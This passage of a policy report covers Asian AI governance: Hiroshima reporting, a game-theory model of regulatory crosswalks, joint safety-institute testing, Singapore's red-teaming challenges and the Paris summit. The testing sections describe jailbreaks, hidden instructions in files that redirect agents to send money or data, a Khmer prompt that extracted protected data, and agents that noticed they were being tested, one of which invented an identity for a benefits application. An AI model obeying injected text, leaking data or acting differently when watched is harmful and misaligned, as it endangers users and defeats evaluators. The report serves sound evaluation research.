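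A sensible first agreement would be between two countries that already trust each other's regulators, and would cover one narrow product, such as chatbots that give medical information. The ASEAN working group on digital trade standards could then offer the text to other members, who could join once they had the necessary laboratories.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 has tried another approach, in which companies answer the same questions about how they manage AI risk. Its Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, produced guiding principles and the voluntary code of conduct, according to the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from Canada's ISED.

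The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire on how it identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, among other subjects, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can therefore compare a developer in Tokyo with one in California without either place changing its laws. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and two companies may both report that they carry out red teaming when one spent an afternoon on it and the other three months. A standard such as the one Singapore has proposed would make these reports much more informative.

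Japan is the only Asian member of the G7, and its companies have been prominent among those reporting. Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank were in the first group to publish answers, in April 2025. Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. Its Asian members include South Korea, Singapore and Thailand. Members express support for the principles but are not obliged to make their companies report.

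The code suits a large developer better than the typical Southeast Asian company, which buys a model and builds a service on it. ISED wrote its guide because smaller companies had reported difficulty applying the Hiroshima principles to their circumstances.

### Why states map instead of merging

A simple game with illustrative numbers helps explain why governments publish so many crosswalks and so few common rules. States A and B each have their own AI rule. Keeping its own rule is worth 2 to a state, because the rule fits its laws and politics. A shared rule adds 3 for each state, because companies have to comply only once.

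| | B uses A's rule | B uses B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's rule** | A gets 5, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| **A uses B's rule** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 5 |

Both states do better under either shared rule than under separate ones, but each wants the shared rule to be its own. Once they share A's rule, B has no reason to leave, since its payoff would drop from 3 to 2.

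The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982), distinguished problems of this kind from those in which each state is tempted to cheat. Coordination needs little policing once states agree, so weak enforcement is not the main obstacle here. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) focused on the earlier stage, when states choose between arrangements that would all leave them better off. Drawing on cases such as broadcasting and the radio spectrum, Krasner argued that the choice depended heavily on power. In the game, a powerful A could insist on its own rule and leave B with 3.

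A crosswalk gives B another option. Suppose it lets both states keep their own rules and recovers a share *f* of the 3 points that a shared rule would add. Each state then gets 2 + 3*f*.

| Share recovered (*f*) | Payoff to each state | Joint total | Does B prefer it to A's rule? | Is the total above the 8 from a shared rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 1/3 | 3 | 6 | Indifferent | No |
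| 1/2 | 3.5 | 7 | Yes | No |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 | Yes | Equal |
| 5/6 | 4.5 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

B prefers the crosswalk to adopting A's rule above one-third, but the two states together are better off with the crosswalk only above two-thirds. Between those values, a crosswalk can block a better common rule. At one-half, for example, B gains half a point by refusing A's rule, while A loses one and a half points.

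A could solve this by compensating B. If A adopted the shared rule and gave B 0.75 from its gain, A would have 4.25 and B 3.75, both more than the 3.5 each would get from the crosswalk. Governments compensate each other this way, though seldom openly. The compensation could be training places, investment or easier market access.

A jointly written standard could also solve this problem. If an ISO text is a compromise that preserves half the value of each state's own rule, each state gets 1 + 3 = 4. Neither then prefers a crosswalk unless *f* is above two-thirds, which is exactly when the crosswalk is better for the two states together. This is a good argument for putting effort into SC 42 even when a crosswalk would be quicker, provided the compromise is real. If the text were just A's rule under an ISO number, B would be in the same position as before.

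The game has two equal states and one rule, whereas Asia has dozens of governments of very different sizes, with rules on many subjects. It gives each government a single view, though its trade and security ministries may want opposite things. It leaves out harm to other countries, so it is a poor guide to rules on AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also leaves out learning. Officials who spend a year comparing two frameworks may find ways to bring them closer together, as IMDA seems to have done with NIST's wording, and the crosswalk would then help produce a common rule.

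Nobody appears to have measured *f* for any of the Asian crosswalks, though a rough estimate would not be hard to make. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours of work to meet a second country's framework from scratch and 600 hours with the crosswalk. A shared rule would have saved all 1,000 hours and the crosswalk saves 400, so *f* is about 0.4. With the payoffs used here, that value is high enough for the second country to refuse a shared rule, but too low for the two countries together to be better off without one.

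## Joint testing by AI safety institutes

Mutual recognition depends on laboratories testing AI in roughly the same way. Since late 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes has worked toward similar methods by having several countries test the same models together. The network grew out of the summit series, and its Asian members are Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Singapore has led at least part of every joint exercise so far, and it also runs tests with Asian countries outside the network.

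### Who belongs to the network

Institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the statement of intent at the Seoul summit. Its *Mission statement* (2024) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The member institutes and offices describe themselves as technical organisations, and joining gave them no new power over AI developers.

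The membership was the same in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. India is not a member, although in January 2025 it announced a safety institute built around universities and research centres. China is not a member either. Its nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in February 2025, which links existing universities and laboratories.

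In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done with theirs. The American institute, part of NIST, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement before the New Delhi summit, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement. The network's new name describes its work fairly well, since the members' joint publications cover how to measure models, not how much risk to accept.

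The network's ties to the summits have loosened a little. It planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it held its San Diego meeting and its July 2026 meeting in Seoul alongside academic machine learning conferences.

### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the first exercise, in November 2024, as a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. The United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role in all three exercises. They had found no later published exercise by October 2026.

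| Date | Leaders | What they tested | Asian institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One model on three benchmarks | Singapore |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages); Britain (cybersecurity) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking skills | Singapore, Japan |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); Britain (cybersecurity) | AI agents, partly in nine languages | Singapore, South Korea |

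### Do safeguards work outside English?

In February 2025, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also refuse it in other languages, such as Malay or Farsi. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

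A complete set had 699 prompts, including 251 jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts on both models using its Moonshot toolkit. A third AI model, the "judge", marked the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, as did people who spoke each language.

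Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. The institutes did not say which model had which score. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Jailbreaks were the most effective attack, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model dealt acceptably with only about half of them. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

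Both models date from 2024 and much newer ones have overtaken them, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The findings about the judge are less dated. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on 5 per cent or less in English, Malay, Kiswahili and Cantonese.

Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one test, the user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the DNA test.

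In Japanese, the automated judge's rate of disagreement with human graders was larger than the gap between languages it was supposed to help measure, which is a serious problem for automated testing. Some of its errors may have cancelled out, but a laboratory without human graders could not have known whether they had.

Evaluators sometimes needed to know local laws and customs as well as the language. Canada's team translated the Cantonese prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts were no longer valid tests of misuse. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a flat "no", which would sound rude, so a grader who looked only for direct refusals would miss some refusals.

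Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, trying several judges, having graders check each other's work and running each test more than once. Their own published results come from a single run per language.

### Agents are harder to test

The third exercise tested agents that use tools such as email or a web browser. The network released the results in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Britain, Australia and the EU ran the cybersecurity tests. Singapore's part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included.

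*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

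Human graders passed the larger of the two agents on 46 per cent of tasks on average, with results from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller agent averaged 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35. The institutes did not name either model.

These results are much lower than the earlier scores of 85 and 74 per cent, and Seah and colleagues think that agents are probably harder to make safe. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, and the pass rate for agents also depends on their competence. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A pass rate of 23 per cent therefore does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 77 per cent of cases.

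The testing also used only 156 tasks. With a pass rate near 40 per cent, chance alone could easily move a result by 8 percentage points in either direction, so most of the gaps between languages are weak evidence of real differences.

The institutes used two AI judges this time, and both did worse than the single judge had done on chat answers. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Agents passed about 35 per cent of tasks overall, so a judge that failed every task would have disagreed with the humans about 35 per cent of the time, which is no worse than the AI judges did in their worst languages.

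The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. This makes comparisons between languages particularly risky. If a judge scores an agent 10 points too high in Hindi and 10 points too low in Mandarin (invented figures), equally safe behavior in the two languages will appear 20 points apart.

In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. One agent made up an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. Unrealistic tools probably caused some of these cases. But if an agent can tell a test from real life, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of what it will do for a real customer.

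Other institutes ran variations of the tests. South Korea's institute changed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, except for one large model in the fraud tests, possibly because a judge marked its answers wrongly. A single laboratory could have run these checks, but institutes can complete more of them by sharing the work.

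### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

China and India do not take part in the network's exercises, but institutions from both countries joined a test that Singapore organised in late 2024. IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit specialising in AI testing, invited 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) calls the test the first such exercise focused on the Asia-Pacific.

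The participants tried to get biased answers from four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. Beforehand, each country's experts chose the kinds of bias that worried them most. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among the organisers' general categories.

IMDA told the experts to write like ordinary users, not attackers. They still submitted 2,209 answers as biased in the in-person challenge, and trained graders accepted 1,335 of them. A single prompt was enough in 86 per cent of the accepted cases. Questions about favourable traits were particularly likely to draw out bias. A model might avoid naming the poorest city in China but readily name the richest, or say which South Korean province had the prettiest people.

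Gender bias was the largest category, with 26.1 per cent of the accepted cases. Bias about race, religion or ethnicity made up 22.8 per cent, and bias about region or nationality 22.6 per cent. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the cases and English prompts 30.6 per cent.

These figures count successful attempts, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so they don't show that the models were more than twice as biased outside English. Participants may also have been better at writing revealing prompts in their own language, as IMDA acknowledges. The challenge was good at finding failures that a test designer in California might never have thought of, but it was not designed to measure how common they are.

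Singapore held a second challenge in 2026, this time on data leaks. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to extract protected data from simulated AI apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports early results in which some apps protected their data in one conversation but revealed it in another after the same prompt.

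Language again made a difference. Working in English, one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract the data from an app. In Khmer, the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the app, with less Khmer in its training data, may not have connected "special words" with the information it was supposed to protect. This is one person and one app, so it can't establish how often such failures happen, but it shows that the language problem persisted in the models of 2024.

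The second challenge also brought regional officials and the network together. Japan's safety institute was a partner, and ASEAN's working group on AI governance and the French and South Korean safety institutes sent observers.

### Testing products as well as models

Most of these exercises tested a model, or a model with a few simulated tools. A bank's customer chatbot is more complicated and may combine a purchased model with the bank's own documents, a filter for bad answers and a connection to account records. Even if the model passed every safety test, the chatbot could still reveal one customer's balance to another.

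Singapore announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It pairs specialist testing companies with organisations that already use generative AI, and they test the working product together. The aim is to turn lessons from particular cases into general advice on "what and how to test", according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*, a law firm's summary.

The government also wants the pilot to shape future standards and help the market for independent AI testing grow, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. These aims are mostly compatible, but testing companies stand to gain from advice that recommends more testing. Organisations that volunteer for a pilot are also likely to be more careful than average, so their results would be a poor guide to the safety of a typical chatbot.

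The network has since taken up the same question. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the New Delhi summit, lists the testing of whole systems among the questions the members had not settled. By July 2026 Singapore's institute had written a paper on such testing that recommends realistic test environments and a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and human graders.

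### Good measurements, but no pass mark

Before New Delhi, the members had also agreed on eight principles for testing, including that testers should state their purpose in advance, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, turned some of these principles into its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for independent testers who use existing tests and score the results with software.

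The network advises that, to compare two models fairly, testers should always use the same marking criteria and the same graders. They may vary the prompts, because wording that suits one model can hide what another can do. They should also check automated marks against human ones on a representative sample, which the joint exercises had shown to be necessary. Much of the advice builds on a draft guide from NIST, but it also refers testers to Singapore's Moonshot and to IMDA's starter kit for testing AI applications. Singapore's tools may therefore reach testers in other countries who have never read its governance frameworks.

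The guidance does not cover agents or red teaming, though the members plan to work on agents next. It also does not cover how to interpret results. If laboratories in Seoul and Singapore both use the shared method and find that a chatbot gives acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time, they have good reason to think they have measured the same thing, but they cannot use the method to decide whether 85 per cent is good enough. That rate might be tolerable for a chatbot that recommends films but far too low for one that advises on medicines.

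Setting the pass mark is a political decision, and governments could set different marks for the same test. South Korea could write one into its guideline on high-impact AI, and Vietnam a stricter one into its conformity assessments. Until a government sets a mark, a bad result in a joint exercise does not oblige the developer or anyone else to act, and the institutes have no power to take the model off the market. Customers could not use the 2025 results to choose a safer model either, because the exercises did not link scores to particular models.

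Joint testing can also leave a few institutes with most of the control. Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain both led and ran models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya ran none. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking instructions. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network had no Indian institute to help with the first two.

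Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. This would help countries such as Indonesia or Cambodia if they joined, since they might otherwise spend years translating other people's tests. But results are easier to compare when one laboratory runs every test with the same settings. A reasonable compromise would be for the lead institute to run the full test and for each country to independently repeat the part in its own language, as Japan and Australia did in the multilingual exercise.

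### The Singapore Consensus

Some of these problems need new research, such as how to test a model that can detect it is being tested. In April 2025 Singapore invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to a conference to agree on what researchers should study first. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three areas. Risk assessment covers measuring how likely and severe a harm is, including ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it. Development covers how to specify, design and verify a trustworthy system. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

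The Consensus has contributors rather than signatories, and they did not represent their employers. The planning committee included Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

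Song and colleagues compare AI with aviation to explain why rivals might cooperate. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash is bad for both. AI developers could likewise share methods for evaluating risk, or agree on the level of risk at which they should act. The comparison works best for research that brings little commercial advantage. Developers would be less willing to share a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful.

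Singapore held a second conference in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 list had no one from China's large technology companies, but the new one includes employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, along with an official from India's IT ministry. Singapore has therefore brought American, Chinese and Indian experts together to work on research priorities, which the network of institutes has not done.

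The new version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which was only a small part of "control" in 2025. It covers ways to prepare for failures that were not prevented, such as repairing software flaws faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. For example, an agent should have only the access it needs, and people should be able to trace its actions and interrupt it. Workable tools already exist for some of these principles, but methods for keeping groups of agents stable are still at the research stage.

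Bengio and colleagues also describe models' awareness of being tested as a practical obstacle to safety testing, which makes the seven cases in the agent exercise look like an early warning. They add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. This is worrying because the AI judges in the joint exercises missed much of what human graders caught. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

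## Regional sessions and the Paris AI Action Summit

Singapore and Japan released their joint report on multilingual safety testing at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Other Asian governments and universities held meetings before, during and after the summit to connect the region's concerns with the global agenda. The public drafts show no sign that any of these meetings changed the statement governments signed. India had a much better opportunity to influence the statement because it co-chaired the summit.

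### How France prepared the summit

President Emmanuel Macron put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, in charge of preparing the summit. Five other envoys each took a theme and worked with an international contact group, according to a note from the Council of the European Union. The themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The trust theme included the risks of advanced models.

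The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions, more than 800 participants in the contact groups, and about 100 "Road to the Summit" events around the world. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives the number of contact group participants as more than 700 and adds that the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

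Most of these people probably had little say in the result. The public-interest group had more than 200 members and had met three times when the AI Action Summit issued its press kit. Giving every member three minutes to speak at one meeting would have taken more than ten hours. Steering committee members and the people who helped run the groups had more influence.

India belonged to the Paris summit's steering committee and all five working groups, and it co-chaired the group on global governance. Australia also sat on the steering committee and in working groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Both countries represented themselves rather than ASEAN or APEC.

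The governance group had the most to do with regional rules. techUK (2025), a British trade association, reports that the group started from a gap in participation, with seven countries taking part in the major international AI initiatives and 119 absent. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations for seven months. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. Singh and Verdier explain in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the members tried to map what AI governance needs before designing any framework. They counted codes of conduct and open standards as governance, as well as regulation.

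Singh and Verdier describe the group's exchanges as "inconclusive" on two questions that matter a great deal to Asian regulators: how to make standards and policies interoperable, and how to combine global rules with national or regional preferences. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, including regional ones, based on reports from the organisations behind them. Singh and Verdier could not check these reports, so they gave the review only to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the UN officials working on the Global Digital Compact. Other readers therefore would not know whether it included ASEAN's guides.

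### Meetings before the summit

On 21 October 2024 a consultancy in Washington held an invitation-only meeting for officials and civil society from "Global Majority" countries, a term for the mostly poorer countries where over 80 per cent of the world's people live. CAS Strategies' *Global Action Forum* lists the main aim as a policy agenda to inform the Paris summit. Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, were featured speakers, so participants could put their case directly to people preparing the summit. Asia was less visible, as the only government official from a Global Majority country among the featured speakers was Kenya's technology envoy.

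The forum's report called for prosperity "anchored in equity and sustainability", and four months later the summit produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The similar wording is weak evidence that the report influenced the statement, because UN documents have used such language for years and the French organisers had been working on public-interest AI since the summer.

Two other preparatory meetings had hosts in the Asia-Pacific. Australia's National AI Centre held an AI leadership summit in October 2024 as an official event before the Paris summit. Because about 100 events had this status, it shows only that the organisers approved of the meeting, not that they used anything from it.

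The other was better placed. On 25 January 2025, sixteen days before the summit, Indian and French officials and experts met behind closed doors in Bengaluru for a roundtable called "Roadmap for the AI Action Summit 2025". The host, IISc (the Indian Institute of Science), lists six objectives:

- a unified approach to global AI governance
- a better understanding of AI's effects, including on work
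- a smaller digital divide and less market concentration
- common and open AI infrastructure
- cultural and linguistic diversity
- the skills, data and computing power that innovation needs

Abhishek Singh co-chaired the roundtable in Bengaluru, and Verdier's deputy, Arthur Barichard, spoke at it. Either could have taken ideas from it directly into the final preparations. But the schedule in *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, published by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, allowed only 55 minutes for six objectives, or about nine minutes each. The meeting was also bilateral, with six listed participants from each country, and had no mandate to represent Asia.

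The Indian account combines the conclusions of this roundtable and a second one in Paris, so it is hard to tell what the participants had agreed by January. They clearly disagreed about "sovereign" AI models, which a country builds to avoid depending on foreign ones. Some saw these as a natural step towards autonomy, while others worried that they would divide countries and make cooperation harder. Vietnam's later rules on AI sovereignty show that the worry was reasonable.

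### Asia's place in the statement

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, competition, good jobs and environmental sustainability. It announces a platform to support public-interest AI, welcomes an observatory on AI's use of energy, and recognises a need for a network of observatories on work. India was the only Asian country among the platform's nine founding members, and Australia joined the network on work.

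In the statement, governments praised the Seoul summit, acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process and looked forward to meetings in Thailand and China, all hosted or led by individual Asian countries. They also acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the EU and the Council of Europe, but did not acknowledge any text from ASEAN or another Asian regional body.

The statement could have cited two ASEAN guides, one a year old and the other just published. One explanation for the omission is that the African Union's Commission signed the statement as an organisation and ASEAN did not, so nobody may have been asking for an ASEAN reference. A strategy for a continent is also easier to list beside UN resolutions than advice to companies on how to supervise a credit-scoring model.

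African organisations were also more visible in Paris. *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) lists a closed-door discussion on AI in Africa inside the summit venue, a ministerial meeting of Smart Africa (an alliance of 40 countries) and a dinner on disinformation in Africa. It lists no equivalent session on Asia. But the Forum was only one of many organisers, and French institutions have particularly close ties with Africa. The reference to the African strategy was already in a draft from January, so these sessions cannot have led to it.

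Safety received one short paragraph, in which the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, Hersey (2025) reports that an early draft had promised "clear monitoring" of progress on those commitments, but that this promise was dropped, along with mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes.

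Australia's experience suggests that helping to prepare the summit guaranteed little influence over its final statement. In the trust track, Australia had worked on the network of institutes, an international scientific report on AI safety, and the companies' safety commitments, all of which grew out of the first two summits. Of these, the final statement mentions only the commitments, and it includes no request for anyone to check them.

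South Korea had a similar disappointment. At the summit it co-hosted in Seoul, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks of an advanced model become severe, and aimed to prepare proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention these thresholds. Shortly before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement and quoted Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's safety institute, calling it little more than "platitudes".

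The number of participants explains part of this. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* contrasts the 100 people from about 30 countries invited to Bletchley with the more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries in Paris. France gained a wider range of signatures than either earlier summit by accepting less specific wording, much as APEC does. A large group could still have agreed to keep monitoring promises that companies had already made, but the French government also wanted a summit about investment and opportunity.

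### Who signed

The best-supported count of signatories is 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Reports at the time varied from 58 to 61, partly because the French president's office first published a faulty list. Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 numbered country entries but lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57 countries. The French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58. Both versions are dated 11 February. Cambodia may have signed late, or an official may have left it out of the English version by mistake.

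The higher figures probably come from counting organisations as countries. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reported 58 countries plus the two regional bodies on the day. The Indian government's account of the roundtables gives 60 countries, which matches that total if the EU and the African Union Commission are counted as countries. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries and CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", one more than the corrected list, but neither identifies the extra signatory. Reuters reported that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so journalists may have been counting while the list was still changing. The Canadian copy lists the same 58 countries, with no later additions.

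The first list also included 15 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and an association of Latin American internet companies. None was an Asian regional body. The corrected list kept only the EU and the African Union Commission.

Four of ASEAN's ten members at the time are on the corrected list of signatories: Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. China, India, Japan and South Korea also signed. Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam did not, although Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and co-hosted an official side event at the summit. Missing signatures are poor evidence of opposition, but they mean that ASEAN had no common position in Paris, just as it had none later in New Delhi.

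Asian governments that readily supported a broad statement were more selective about the other texts, and much less willing to sign one about a particular use of AI. Asia Times reports that India was the only Asian signatory of a charter on AI in the public interest, and that no Asian country joined a declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention during the summit.

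### Why the United States and Britain refused

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal. CSIS reports that American officials objected to the summit statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, according to DW (2025). The summit statement contains no regulation, so the Americans presumably objected to the policy direction it suggested.

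Britain had almost the opposite complaint. According to Twycross (2025), a British minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords, the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. A British spokesperson had given the *Financial Times* the same explanation in nearly the same words in February.

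Some observers suspected that Britain had declined to sign the communique to please Washington. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* reported that Downing Street denied this, saying the decision was "about our own national interest". The government gave the same explanation for five months, but this is only modest support for it, since a government with a different motive would also have kept its explanation consistent. Britain did sign other texts in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

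France and India could not easily have satisfied both Britain and the United States. A stronger section on security might have won over Britain but not the United States, which disliked words in the statement's title. Removing those words would have offended many of the developing countries that the hosts had spent months trying to include.

Japan, South Korea and Australia, all US allies, signed alongside China despite Washington's decision not to sign. The text was non-binding, so signing created no legal obligations, but it shows that they did not adopt the American objections.

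### Events beside the summit

The most clearly regional session in Paris covered Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Australia and Malaysia co-hosted it at the Australian embassy as an official side event on safe and responsible AI. Beforehand, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney held an expert roundtable for the Australian government on how infrastructure, policy and training could help the region adopt AI safely. According to the institute, senior people from governments, companies and civil society then used the experts' findings to discuss priorities for action, investment and regulation.

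According to HTI's description of the project, the organisers saw many states' lack of governance frameworks, reliable infrastructure, technical skills and money as obstacles. These findings about the region's needs are too general to trace into an international text, because almost any meeting about AI in developing countries would produce the same list.

Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, Brendan Dowling, justified the project by saying that few global AI initiatives had been designed with the Pacific and Southeast Asia or held there, and that "too often key regional stakeholders are not included in discussions" (HTI). Holding the first two events in Paris did little to include those stakeholders, since an official from Vientiane or Suva would have had to fly to Europe to attend, though ministers and company executives were already in Paris.

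Besides the report with Japan, Singapore used the summit to announce its Global AI Assurance Pilot and publish the results of its regional red-teaming challenge. These gave other governments something practical to copy, but Singapore did not offer them as amendments to the summit statement. Asia Times, in an article by a lawyer who runs a rights consultancy in Taipei, treats them as typical of an Asian preference for practical projects over arguments about regulation. That description fits Singapore. It also fits South Korea, whose privacy regulator joined its counterparts from Australia, Britain, France and Ireland in a statement on data governance. It fits Japan and India less well because both also signed statements of principles.

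Verdier co-chaired the second India-France roundtable, held at Sciences Po, a Paris university, from 5.00 to 6.30 pm on the first day of the summit. Press Information Bureau's *Second India-France AI Policy Roundtable* (2025) reports calls for multilingual models, shared computing power and globally accepted terms and standards. The statement was hours from release by then, so the participants' proposals were more useful for cooperation between the two countries than for shaping it. In Paris, India and France also issued their own declaration on AI, planned a joint research centre and arranged places for ten Indian start-ups at a French incubator.

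Chinese experts also took part in the unofficial debate about safety. At an event the day before the summit, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, told Yoshua Bengio that the scientific report he had led was "very, very long". Fu had finished 100 pages of the 400-page Chinese translation. Hersey took the remark as disparagement, although Fu had probably read more of the report than most officials in Paris.

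### When the wording was settled

Three versions of the statement can be compared to test whether these meetings mattered. The draft that Transformer published is dated 30 January and differs from the final text only in the number of countries, the footnotes and trivial details. EU governments approved the statement by written procedure on 6 February, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025).

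| Date | Event |
|---|---|
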